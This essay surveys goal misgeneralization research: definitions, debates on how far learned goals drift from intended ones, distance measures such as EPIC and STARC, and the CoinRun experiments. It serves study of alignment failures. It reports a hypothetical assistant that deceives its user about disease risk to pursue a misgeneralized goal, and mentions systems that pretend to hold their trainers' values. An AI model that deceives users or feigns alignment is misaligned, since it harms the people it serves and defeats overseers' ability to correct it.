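# How far learned goals strayed from intended goals in documented cases of goal misgeneralization

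## What is goal misgeneralization, and how far off are learned goals expected to be?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a situation unlike those it trained on, but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This happens even though the feedback it got in training was correct. The system behaved as intended during training because the goal it learned led to the same behavior there as the intended goal.

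People have publicly discussed the idea of goal misgeneralization since at least 2016, and the first demonstrations in trained agents were presented at an academic conference in 2022. Those experiments showed that the failure can happen, but not how far a learned goal is likely to be from the intended one. Some people expect the learned goal to be wrong only in a detail, while others expect it to have almost nothing to do with what the designers wanted.

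Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment (often a simple video game) and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it observes, usually stored in the weights of a neural network. After training, the reward no longer affects the agent. The agent keeps following the policy it learned, and that policy doesn't have to refer to the reward.

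Training tests a policy only in the situations it includes. A difference between those situations and later ones is called a distribution shift, and it can cause goals that training could not distinguish to lead to different behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes, earning 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. If the agent later enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it may go to the blue doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earned about as much as the intended one during training. Because both goals earn the same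 reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the learning system's tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit its training equally well, and partly on luck.

### The two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put two conditions on the term. The policy must earn low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine running its course. To make "look more like" exact, they borrow a framework from Orseau and colleagues (2018) that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the policy did. One explanation treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule $d$. Each explanation averages over its candidates,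 weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d v(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

Here $w(R)$ and $v(d)$ are the weights, and $P$ is the probability of seeing that trajectory if the candidate is correct. $A$ is the score of the agent explanation, and $D$ is the score of the device explanation.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and $A(\tau) > D(\tau)$ on average over the policy's trajectories. Each candidate goal also has a probability proportional to its term in the first sum, $w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)$, so in principle one can estimate which wrong goal the policy has, as well as whether it has one.

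One can in principle compute the probability that a policy is an agent pursuing a goal, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Langosco and colleagues did it in a small gridworld where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere had an appropriately low probability of about 0.07. For their video-game agents, they informally proposed a goal that fits the behaviour, and they concede that other goals might also fit. Any measure of how far a learned goal strayed therefore depends on which description of the goal one accepts.

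In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define the term so that it also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning, such as language models. In their terms, a model is capable of a task in some setting if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

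Shah and colleagues' definition adds a capability requirement, which matters in borderline cases. Suppose an agent learned to fetch a coin that was always in the same place, and it cannot recognize a coin anywhere else. When the coin is moved, the agent runs competently to the old place and gets no reward. This is goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, but by Shah and colleagues' it counts only if a little tuning would teach the agent to recognize the coin. Otherwise, the agent lacks the capability. Neither definition requires the system to have an explicit representation of its goal, let alone a desire. "Goal" here means a description that fits what the system competently does.

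### Two neighbouring failures

When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of its world upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, in which a competent agent pursues the wrong goal. Both kinds of agent fail at the intended task, but the competent one can steer into states that an incompetent agent would never reach by accident, and it can do worse than an agent that stands still.

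Capability failures and goal misgeneralization also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) illustrates this with a policy that uses one model to predict the outcome of each plan and another to score those outcomes. Better predictions reduce capability failures, but if the scoring model is biased, they make matters worse because the policy plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

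Misspecification is a fault in the reward or feedback. Ngo and colleagues describe an example in which people rated videos of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, and the raters rewarded it. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct for every situation it covered, but it didn't cover them all. Langosco and colleagues in effect distinguish the two by the system's score on its reward function, which is high when the system exploits a misspecified reward and low when its goal has misgeneralized.

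The test works well when the reward is a line of code, but less well when it is based on many human raters' opinions, because nobody may know exactly what their feedback rewarded. For this reason, Shah and colleagues list one of their language-model examples as only a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

The best-documented cases come from two papers. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that ran to the end of a level instead of to a coin, went to a corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, preferred a yellow gem to a red line after training on yellow lines, and gathered more keys than they could use. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described gridworld agents that collected too many shields or cut down too many trees, an agent that followed its partner along the wrong route, and the language model Gopher asking needless questions. They also described a possible case, in which the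 language model InstructGPT explained how to shoplift. The team invites further examples for a public spreadsheet (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*).

### The case for gross divergence

The gross-divergence expectation is the view that a misgeneralizing system's goal will have little in common with the intended one once circumstances change. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue for it in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* list related questions, including why training for helpfulness would produce a system with the wrong goals and how training neural networks differs from natural selection.

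The argument usually starts with natural selection, treated as a training process whose reward is inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, through its own offspring and its relatives'). Over a very long time, this process produced minds that mostly care about food, love, comfort and the good opinion of their neighbours, all of which used to correlate with leaving descendants, rather than about fitness itself. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the creatures that would have resulted if fitness had become the goal. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, would eat because they had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

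On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that a learned goal may be close to the intended one in training, but that new options will widen the gap. Our ancestors' liking for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, so the difference between "eat what tastes good" and "eat what keeps you alive" hardly mattered until people invented fast food. He expects new technology to have a similar effect on the helpfulness of present AI systems, turning a small difference from what was intended into a large one.

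Proxies can be easier to act on than the goal they stand in for, which would explain why selection favours them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have no reason to protect its toes until it worked out that stubbing one slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain protects its toes without that calculation. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect artificial agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that bring reward more often.

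Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that people conflate. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans are not literally trying to maximize their genetic fitness. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This claim, which relies on the analogy, is more open to argument, as Soares grants.

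Hubinger and colleagues, who popularized the evolution analogy in machine learning, also give the best reply to it. They call it evocative but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, and they point out a specific disanalogy. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but nothing they observed could have taught them that genes exist. To make them care about genes, selection would have had to use DNA to build a model of DNA into the brain, which is hard to do. A neural network trained on human text does encounter concepts like honesty and helpfulness in its data, so training can easily give it goals based on them.

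Defenders of the analogy reasonably reply that our ancestors did have the concept of a grandchild, which was simple and tracked fitness far better than a taste for sweetness does. Yet selection left humans with a strong drive for sex and sweet things and a weaker one for grandchildren. So training may not use the right concept even when it is available.

Another objection is that contraception and fast food are recent, so selection has had almost no time to respond to them, whereas an AI developer can keep correcting a system in new conditions. If selection continued for long enough in a world with contraception, it would probably favour people who want children as such. The human population has also grown enormously over the same period in which human behaviour supposedly diverged from fitness. A commenter on the post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, which argues that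 fitness was never selection's objective, accepts most of the post's facts about evolution but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy for learned goals that differ from the training objective. That seems about right, because the analogy shows that a powerful optimization process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the process's own criterion. But it is only one case from which to estimate the typical distance between the two, and people disagree about how to measure the distance even in that case.

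Hubinger and colleagues make a more abstract argument that doesn't rely on biology. A training environment often lacks the information to distinguish the intended goal from a great many others that would score as well, so most systems that do well in training will have one of those other goals. With so many alternatives, some will probably be simpler to encode than the intended goal, and training tends to favour what is simple, which makes the problem worse.

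Even when the environment contains information about which goal is rewarded, training may fail to use it. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp, not on the button press itself. But a system whose goal is to press the button and a system whose goal is to light the lamp behave identically and earn the same reward. Because training selects on behavior, it may not favor one over the other.

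The weak step in the counting argument is inferring that an unintended goal is likely because many such goals fit the training data. Training doesn't pick among these goals at random. Shah and colleagues note that the possibility of misgeneralization means either goal could result, but inductive biases will usually make one of them much more likely. Counting goals also doesn't measure how far they are from the intended one. The goals that fit a training run include remote ones, but also any number of trivial variants of the intended goal, such as "reach a door, unless it is made of glass". If most of the alternatives were trivial variants, the counting argument would be sound but not very alarming.

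Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future which does not reliably inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. In his main example, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing again and again. It finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels forever as though it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would remove almost all value from the future, but not that every omission would.

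*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this point to trained systems. It argues that alignment has many dimensions, and that a system that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice. It also argues that a system might act nicely most of the time today for many reasons, many of which will not lead to a good outcome.

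This argument allows that the learned goal may be close in content to the intended one, but holds that the loss may still be total. Its examples remove a whole component of human value and leave everything else intact, and it is not clear that learning produces errors of that kind. A system that learns from examples might weight novelty a little too low, which would result in a universe with slightly too little novelty rather than none. The argument also requires a very powerful optimizer that pushes one fixed goal to its limit with nobody able to correct it. A process that allows corrections along the way is much less fragile than one that has to be right the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people get only one try with a sufficiently capable system, which shifts the dispute from the content of learned goals to the power of the systems that hold them.

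### The case for near misses

The near-miss expectation is the view that a misgeneralizing system's goal will be close in content to the intended one. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gives perhaps the clearest argument for it in her essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that the gap between the values people try to train into a system and the values it ends up with may be small, because machine learning systems have already learned other complicated things well. Image generators, for example, produce faces that are very nearly right and don't leave out features such as the nose. She thinks an AI that learned human values that well might act on them better than people do. She adds that more data should shrink the gap, and that she finds it hard to describe a slight error in values, such as a somewhat different concept of justice, that would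 be a disaster.

Language models offer further support for this argument. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the 2025 book, Joe Carlsmith notes that current systems first train on vast amounts of human writing, so they plausibly acquire human-like concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, before anyone trains them to act on those concepts. There is some evidence that later training uses these concepts. Ngo and colleagues cite the finding that InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. A goal of following instructions only in English would have fit that training too, but the model generalized more broadly, as its designers would have wanted.

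The standard answer is that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. Any AI clever enough to be dangerous will know what a face is, and it will have a good model of human values, just as it will of chemistry. Carlsmith grants this point. Ngo and colleagues also argue that even if an artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) understands its developers' goals, it will not necessarily adopt them. They draw a further worry from the French example. If capable systems form goals in terms of robust, general concepts, then any wrong goals they form will be robust and general too.

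Grace's example of faces is vulnerable to this objection because training an image generator tests the pictures themselves, so it penalizes errors in them directly. When an agent is trained, its actions are tested, and the goal behind them can differ from the intended one without a penalty, as with the button and the lamp. Grace agrees that in the extreme case, where a system understands its situation and merely pretends to have the values its trainers want, its real values could be almost anything.

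The part of the near-miss argument that survives concerns which goals training finds easily. If a network already has a good concept of the intended goal, learning a policy based on that concept takes little further training, and no crude proxy is needed. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same point against the evolution analogy. It applies much more strongly to a large language model than to a small network trained only on one video game.

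### Approximations and proxies

Hubinger and colleagues draw a distinction that nearly matches the one between the two expectations. They consider learned systems that search for good plans according to an internal objective, and they compare that objective with the training objective. A system is *approximately aligned* if the two are the same function up to some error, which arises because the network could not represent the training objective perfectly. It is *proxy aligned* if its internal objective is a different one that was causally connected with the training objective in the training environment.

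"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates proxy goals with two hypothetical cleaning robots. The first optimizes for the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust back and sweep again. The second optimizes for the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to collect dust, so it also scores well until it finds the soil in the potted plants. This pattern requires only that some event raise both the proxy and the intended objective during training, and the two can be otherwise unrelated.

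An approximation error, by definition, leaves the learned objective close to the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues expect this error to shrink as networks get larger, since a larger network can represent the objective more faithfully. A proxy won't necessarily get closer to the intended objective in the same way, because a larger network can represent "dust in the vacuum cleaner" perfectly well. They do suggest informally that a system might start with proxies and become better aligned as training continues. Pursuing the real objective is more complex because the system must model both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects what the trainers want.

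The correspondence with the two expectations is imperfect, because a proxy can be near or far. "Sweep dusty floors" is a fairly close relative of "keep the floor clean". "Acquire dust" is a more distant one. Every documented case of goal misgeneralization is more naturally a proxy than an approximation, but this leaves the distance open, and it has to be judged case by case. (Hubinger and colleagues mention a further possibility, a system with a bad goal that behaves well only because it reasons badly. A robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean diligently in the mistaken belief that cleaning destroys dirt. Its good behaviour lasts until it learns otherwise.)

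### Near is not the same as harmless

A learned goal can be close to the intended goal in content and still differ from it in its effects. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. The intended goal is to schedule her meetings where she prefers, and the learned goal, which differs by a few words, is to schedule them in restaurants. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, the assistant presses her to go to the restaurant. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

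An essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering, a website on the ethics of preventing suffering, goes further, arguing that an AI with almost the right values could plausibly produce much more suffering than one whose only goal is making paperclips. This might happen because an AI with goals close to human values has reason to fill the world with minds, which could suffer terribly if it were wrong about how they should fare. An AI that only pursues paperclips has less reason to create anything that can suffer.

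The distance between a learned goal and the intended one has at least three aspects, and an argument about one may not apply to the others. Conceptual distance is how much one must change the description of the intended goal to get the learned one. Behavioural distance is how often, in new situations, the agent acts differently from an agent with the intended goal. Outcome loss is how much of the intended reward the agent fails to get.

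Neither camp's view depends on how agents behave in small video games, but each suggests rough predictions about them. If near misses are the rule, the learned goal should involve the intended object but get a condition wrong, such as collecting shields at all times when they are useful only if monsters are present. The agent should act as intended in most new situations and do clearly better than an agent that moves at random. If gross divergence is the rule, the learned goal should leave out the intended object entirely, as "go right" leaves out the coin. The agent should then reach the coin only when the coin happens to be in its path, and its losses should be close to or greater than a random agent's.

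The fragility argument and Soares's remarks on junk food predict an outcome in between, where the learned goal differs only slightly in content from the intended one but leads to heavy losses once the environment offers new options. Such a result would be evidence against inferring safety from closeness, but it would not contradict the claim that learned goals are near misses in content.

The two views also differ on the effect of more varied training. In Grace's account, the gap shrinks steadily as examples accumulate. Those who expect gross divergence can accept that variety removes the proxies it exposes, but reply that any training leaves many features of the world fixed. For present-day systems, Shah and colleagues give examples such as there being no major world war, clean water being cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers not having replaced classical ones. A learned goal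 might come to depend on any of these without anyone noticing.

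## How can the distance between a learned goal and the intended one be measured?

The documented cases include a video-game agent that runs past a coin and a language model that asks its user for the value of 6. Comparing them requires definitions of conceptual distance, behavioural distance and outcome loss precise enough to apply to both.

### Conceptual distance

Conceptual distance has no natural unit, so it is more useful to classify cases by the kind of change that turns a description of the intended goal into a description of the learned one. Four kinds of change cover the documented cases.

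| Kind of change | Intended goal | Learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| A condition drops out | Collect shields while monsters are around | Collect shields |
| A means replaces the end | Open chests | Collect keys |
| A correlated feature or place replaces the target | Reach the cheese | Reach the top right corner |
| Another agent's behaviour replaces the target | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner |

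The kinds of learned goal can be ordered roughly by their distance from the intended one. A goal that is missing only a condition is the closest, because the agent still does something its designers wanted, but at the wrong times. Collecting keys is further away, though keys at least help to open chests. Going to the corner of a maze is further still, because the corner's only connection to the cheese is that the designers always put the cheese there in training. Following a partner is the hardest to place, because its distance from the intended goal depends on how good the partner is.

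This sorting involves judgement and does not come from the papers that describe the cases. Langosco and colleagues sort their agents differently, into directional proxies ("go right"), location proxies ("go to the corner"), ambiguous observations (the yellow gem) and instrumental goals (keys). The first three count here as a correlated feature or place.

The shield-collecting agent's departure from its intended goal can be classified in two ways. Shah and colleagues summarize the intended goal as collecting apples and avoiding monster attacks, and the learned goal as collecting apples and shields. In that summary, a means of protection has become an end. But they also describe a spectrum of goals that fit the training, from preferring shields to apples only when monsters are present to always preferring them, which suggests instead that a condition has dropped out. The key-collecting agent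 can be redescribed in the same way, as having lost the condition "while there are chests left to open". The two kinds of departure are hard to distinguish, and conceptual distance is too imprecise for comparisons finer than "near" and "far".

### Behavioural distance

Behavioural distance is the share of test episodes (complete runs of the task) in which the learned and intended goals lead to different choices. A choice here means the target the agent goes for, not each move, because an agent heading for the cheese and one heading for the corner may take the same first ten steps. Episodes in which the agent gets stuck or dies tell us little about its goal because they reflect a lack of skill, so they are best left out where the published data allow it.

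The measure is easy to misread in two ways. An agent can satisfy the intended goal by accident, for example by touching a coin that happens to lie in its path, which looks like agreement between the goals. The choice of test episodes matters even more. The maze agent, for example, learned to reach red things because every door in training was red. If one later maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the behavioural distance is about 0.01 over all mazes. If researchers test the agent only in mazes of that kind, the distance is 1. Both figures are correct, but the higher one measures only how reliably the agent follows its proxy when the goals conflict, not how often they do. In most experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers make the goals conflict on purpose.

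### Outcome loss

Outcome loss is the intended reward that the agent fails to get, on a scale fixed by two reference points:

$$L=\frac{J_{\text{best}}-J_{\text{agent}}}{J_{\text{best}}-J_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $J$ is the average intended reward per episode in the test environment. $J_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the best policy, $J_{\text{agent}}$ to the agent under study and $J_{\text{baseline}}$ to some simple comparison, such as an agent that moves at random or one that does nothing. The best policy scores 0, the baseline scores 1, and anything worse than the baseline scores more than 1. When nobody knows the best policy, an agent trained directly in the test conditions can stand in for it. (Shah and colleagues' "affinity" score for their tree-cutting agent has the same form, with a random policy at 0 and a greedy one at 1.)

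The division is necessary because reward units are arbitrary. A loss of 8 points is large if the game offers 10 points but small if it offers 1,000. The result depends on the baseline, so a value of $L$ can't be interpreted unless the baseline is stated. Suppose the best policy averages 10 points, the trained agent averages 2, a random agent 4 and an inactive agent 0. Against the inactive agent, $L$ is 8/10, or 0.8, which means the trained agent did better than it would have by doing nothing. Against the random agent, $L$ is 8/6, or about 1.3, which means it did worse than it would have by acting at random.

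*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of scaling to compare reward functions. It divides regret (the reward lost by using one policy instead of another) by the gap between the best and the worst possible policies. With the worst policy as the baseline, $L$ can never exceed 1, but it also can't show whether a competent agent with the wrong goal does more harm than an incompetent one. That comparison matters most for goal misgeneralization, and a random or inactive baseline lets $L$ show it.

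Because $J$ is an average, a rare disaster among many good episodes can also have little effect on it. Where nobody defined a numerical reward, as with the language models, $L$ cannot be calculated until someone chooses a scale.

### A worked example: booking flights

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe a toy case with no neural network, where both the learned and intended goals can be written down exactly. An assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by watching her choices. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). It then searches for three weights that always give the flight Alice chose the highest weighted sum, and uses them to book her future flights.

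Alice's true weights on cost, stops and night are $[-1,-5,-3]$. She dislikes all three, especially stops. The assistant finds $[1,-5,2]$, so it books as though she disliked stops but liked expensive flights and flying at night.

The training data consist of two choices. Alice first chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. She then chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7. This gives four comparisons, and the chosen flight must rank higher in each.

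| Chosen flight (cost, stops, night) | Rejected flight | True values, chosen and rejected | Learned values, chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | −10, −12 | 9, 1 |
| (7, 0, 1) | (8, 1, 0) | −10, −13 | 9, 3 |
| (8, 0, 1) | (5, 1, 1) | −11, −13 | 10, 2 |
| (8, 0, 1) | (7, 1, 0) | −11, −12 | 10, 2 |

Both sets of weights pass all four because every comparison is between a non-stop flight and one with a stop. Alice never had to choose between two flights with the same number of stops, so her choices show that she minds stops a good deal, but not whether she minds paying more.

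Now offer the assistant three new flights.

| Flight (cost, stops, night) | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | −3 | 3 |
| (9, 0, 1) | −12 | 11 |
| (5, 1, 0) | −10 | 0 |

Alice would take the cheap non-stop day flight. The assistant books the expensive night flight, which is the worst of the three for her.

Because the goals are lists of numbers, one can also calculate how similar they are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for weights that point the same way, 0 for unrelated weights and −1 for opposite ones:

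$$\cos\alpha=\frac{(-1)(1)+(-5)(-5)+(-3)(2)}{\sqrt{35}\,\sqrt{30}}=\frac{18}{32.4}\approx 0.56$$

The angle is about 56 degrees. By this measure the learned goal is clearly closer to the true one than a randomly drawn goal would tend to be, but the assistant still chooses the worst flight. If the baseline is a random pick among the three flights, worth −8.33 on average, the outcome loss is 9/5.33, or about 1.7. If the baseline is the worst flight, the loss is exactly 1. An inactive baseline can't be used here, because booking nothing would score 0 by Alice's weights, higher than any of the flights, and the formula only makes sense if the baseline does worse than the best policy.

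Behavioural distance can take almost any value, depending on the choices used to measure it. It is 0 on the two training choices, but 1 on any set of choices between flights that differ only in price, because Alice always wants the cheapest flight and the assistant always books the most expensive.

The case doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of conceptual change either. The assistant got the weight on stops exactly right and reversed the other two. The closest is probably a correlated feature, since both flights Alice chose were at night.

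### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who study reward learning have more general ways to compare two reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why the most obvious one, training an agent on each and comparing the agents' behaviour, can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

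Their alternative, called EPIC, compares the reward functions directly. Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour in every environment. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing about what is best. Nor does *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future reward. EPIC first converts each function to a standard form in which any shaping cancels out. It then takes a sample of moves, the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards over that sample. The distance is

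$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the flight example, the distance depends heavily on which flights are sampled. A booking is a single step, so shaping has no effect and only the correlation matters. If cost, stops and night vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation equals the cosine, 0.56, and the distance is 0.47, a moderate difference. If every flight is non-stop, so that only cost and night vary, the correlation falls to −0.99 and the distance is just under 1, which makes the two goals practically opposite. If the flights differ only in their number of stops, the distance is 0 and the goals are identical.

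Gleave and colleagues built a harder test of the same weakness. In their maze, a small object has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward matches the true one everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, which gives more reward than the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on a random agent's moves, and 0.00005 on the moves of an expert, which never goes near the spot. The distance was large, about 0.40, only when measured on a mixture of the two, which covers more of the maze. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Another reward, which an algorithm had learned from correct labels, was about twice as far from the true reward as Mirage on the random agent's moves, but agents trained on it scored −5.5.

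As with Mirage, the distance between a proxy goal and the intended one will be small if it is calculated over training experience, whatever the learned goal is. Broader coverage helps, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC ends up evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues' STARC measures also standardize the rewards, scale them to a common size and take the distance between them. The main difference is that the standard form accounts for how the environment responds to actions. Two rewards are at distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For a given environment, a small STARC distance is also necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, whereas Gleave and colleagues prove only that a small EPIC distance limits the regret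 of optimal policies. They note that no measure could do more across arbitrary environments, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy scores the same and even opposite rewards cause no regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation with regret of 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

A STARC distance holds only for one environment. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because one can use the environment in which the system will operate. That is reasonable for an experiment with a known test environment, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a learned goal will fare in unforeseen conditions. The estimates can also be rough outside small environments. In a simulated robot arm, a reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90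 when it should have been 0, not so far below the 1.38 for a random reward. The ranking of the rewards was still correct.

Neither measure applies directly to the video-game agents, because both need two explicit reward functions and a trained agent comes with only one, the reward its designers used. Someone would have to guess a reward function for the learned goal, and the measure would then give the distance between the designers' reward and that guess.

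### Does the agent have a goal to measure?

Before guessing a system's goal, one should check that it has one. Comparing "agent" explanations of its behavior, which refer to a goal, with "device" explanations, which describe a mechanism, is meant to test this. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts a falling stone, whose path is easier to explain by physics than by a wish to reach the ground, with the neural network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two kinds of description are about equally simple.

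Orseau and colleagues give both explanations an even chance beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a trajectory $\tau$ came from an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{A(\tau)}{A(\tau)+D(\tau)}$$

where $A$ and $D$ are again the scores of the agent and device explanations.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each agent candidate aims for either one particular square or the marked goal, wherever it is, and takes the best step towards it except for a certain rate of errors. Device candidates respond only to the kind of cell in front of them. The team generated trajectories by rule to imitate four kinds of behaviour, rather than training policies. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

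| Behaviour | $-\log A$ | $-\log D$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Policy knows one path and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the incompetent policy from the rest, but it gives the policy that walks to the wrong place the same probability as the one that always finds the goal. It detects whether a policy has a goal but doesn't measure how far that goal is from the intended one. Measuring that distance would require comparing the candidate goals one by one, and nobody has a list of candidates for a video game seen as pixels. Orseau and colleagues stress that the result depends on the observer's prior assumptions. Langosco and colleagues add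 that systems of several agents don't fit the framework naturally, which matters for any agent that follows a partner.

A deeper objection is that an agent's goal and a reward function may be different kinds of object. A reward function assigns a number to each move within one environment. An agent's goal, if it has one, is defined in terms of the agent's own model of the world, which may omit parts of the environment and include things beyond it. A language model's notion of a helpful answer, for example, is not a function on any set of states that somebody wrote down. The intended goal is also underspecified outside training, since a reward for reaching a coin at the end of a level doesn't by itself settle what should happen in a level with two coins or a picture of a coin.

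The agent may also have several drives instead of a single goal. These drives may have balanced out at the intended behaviour in training but balance differently elsewhere. If so, a single wrong goal inferred from a test describes only how the drives balance in that environment. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They define goals relative to a setting, so in their account a system's behaviour does not reveal a unique goal. Even the flight assistant's bookings would fit a cost weight of 0.999 as well as a weight of 1.

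These objections weaken conceptual distance, EPIC and STARC most, because all three need a description of the learned goal. Outcome loss needs only the intended reward and the agent's score. Behavioural distance, in practice, needs only a record of what the agent chose and a judgement of what it should have chosen. When the measures give different results for a case, outcome loss and behavioural distance are stronger evidence about that test, though they provide less evidence about what the agent would do in a different one.

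## How far did the CoinRun agents stray from collecting the coin?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching monsters or other obstacles. Several research teams trained agents with the coin always in that position, then moved it. The agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging monsters. People can reasonably disagree about how far "get to the end" is from "get the coin", even though this is probably the best-known case of goal misgeneralization and looks like the simplest.

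### The game and the test

OpenAI built CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. A program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels, which vary widely in difficulty. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a level ends when the character dies by hitting an obstacle, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points in Shah and colleagues' version. OpenAI's web page of the same title gives an average episode length of 100 steps, so an agent that overshoots the coin usually has plenty of time to go back for it.

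Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) were the first to move the coin, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, then ran it in new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes hit the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

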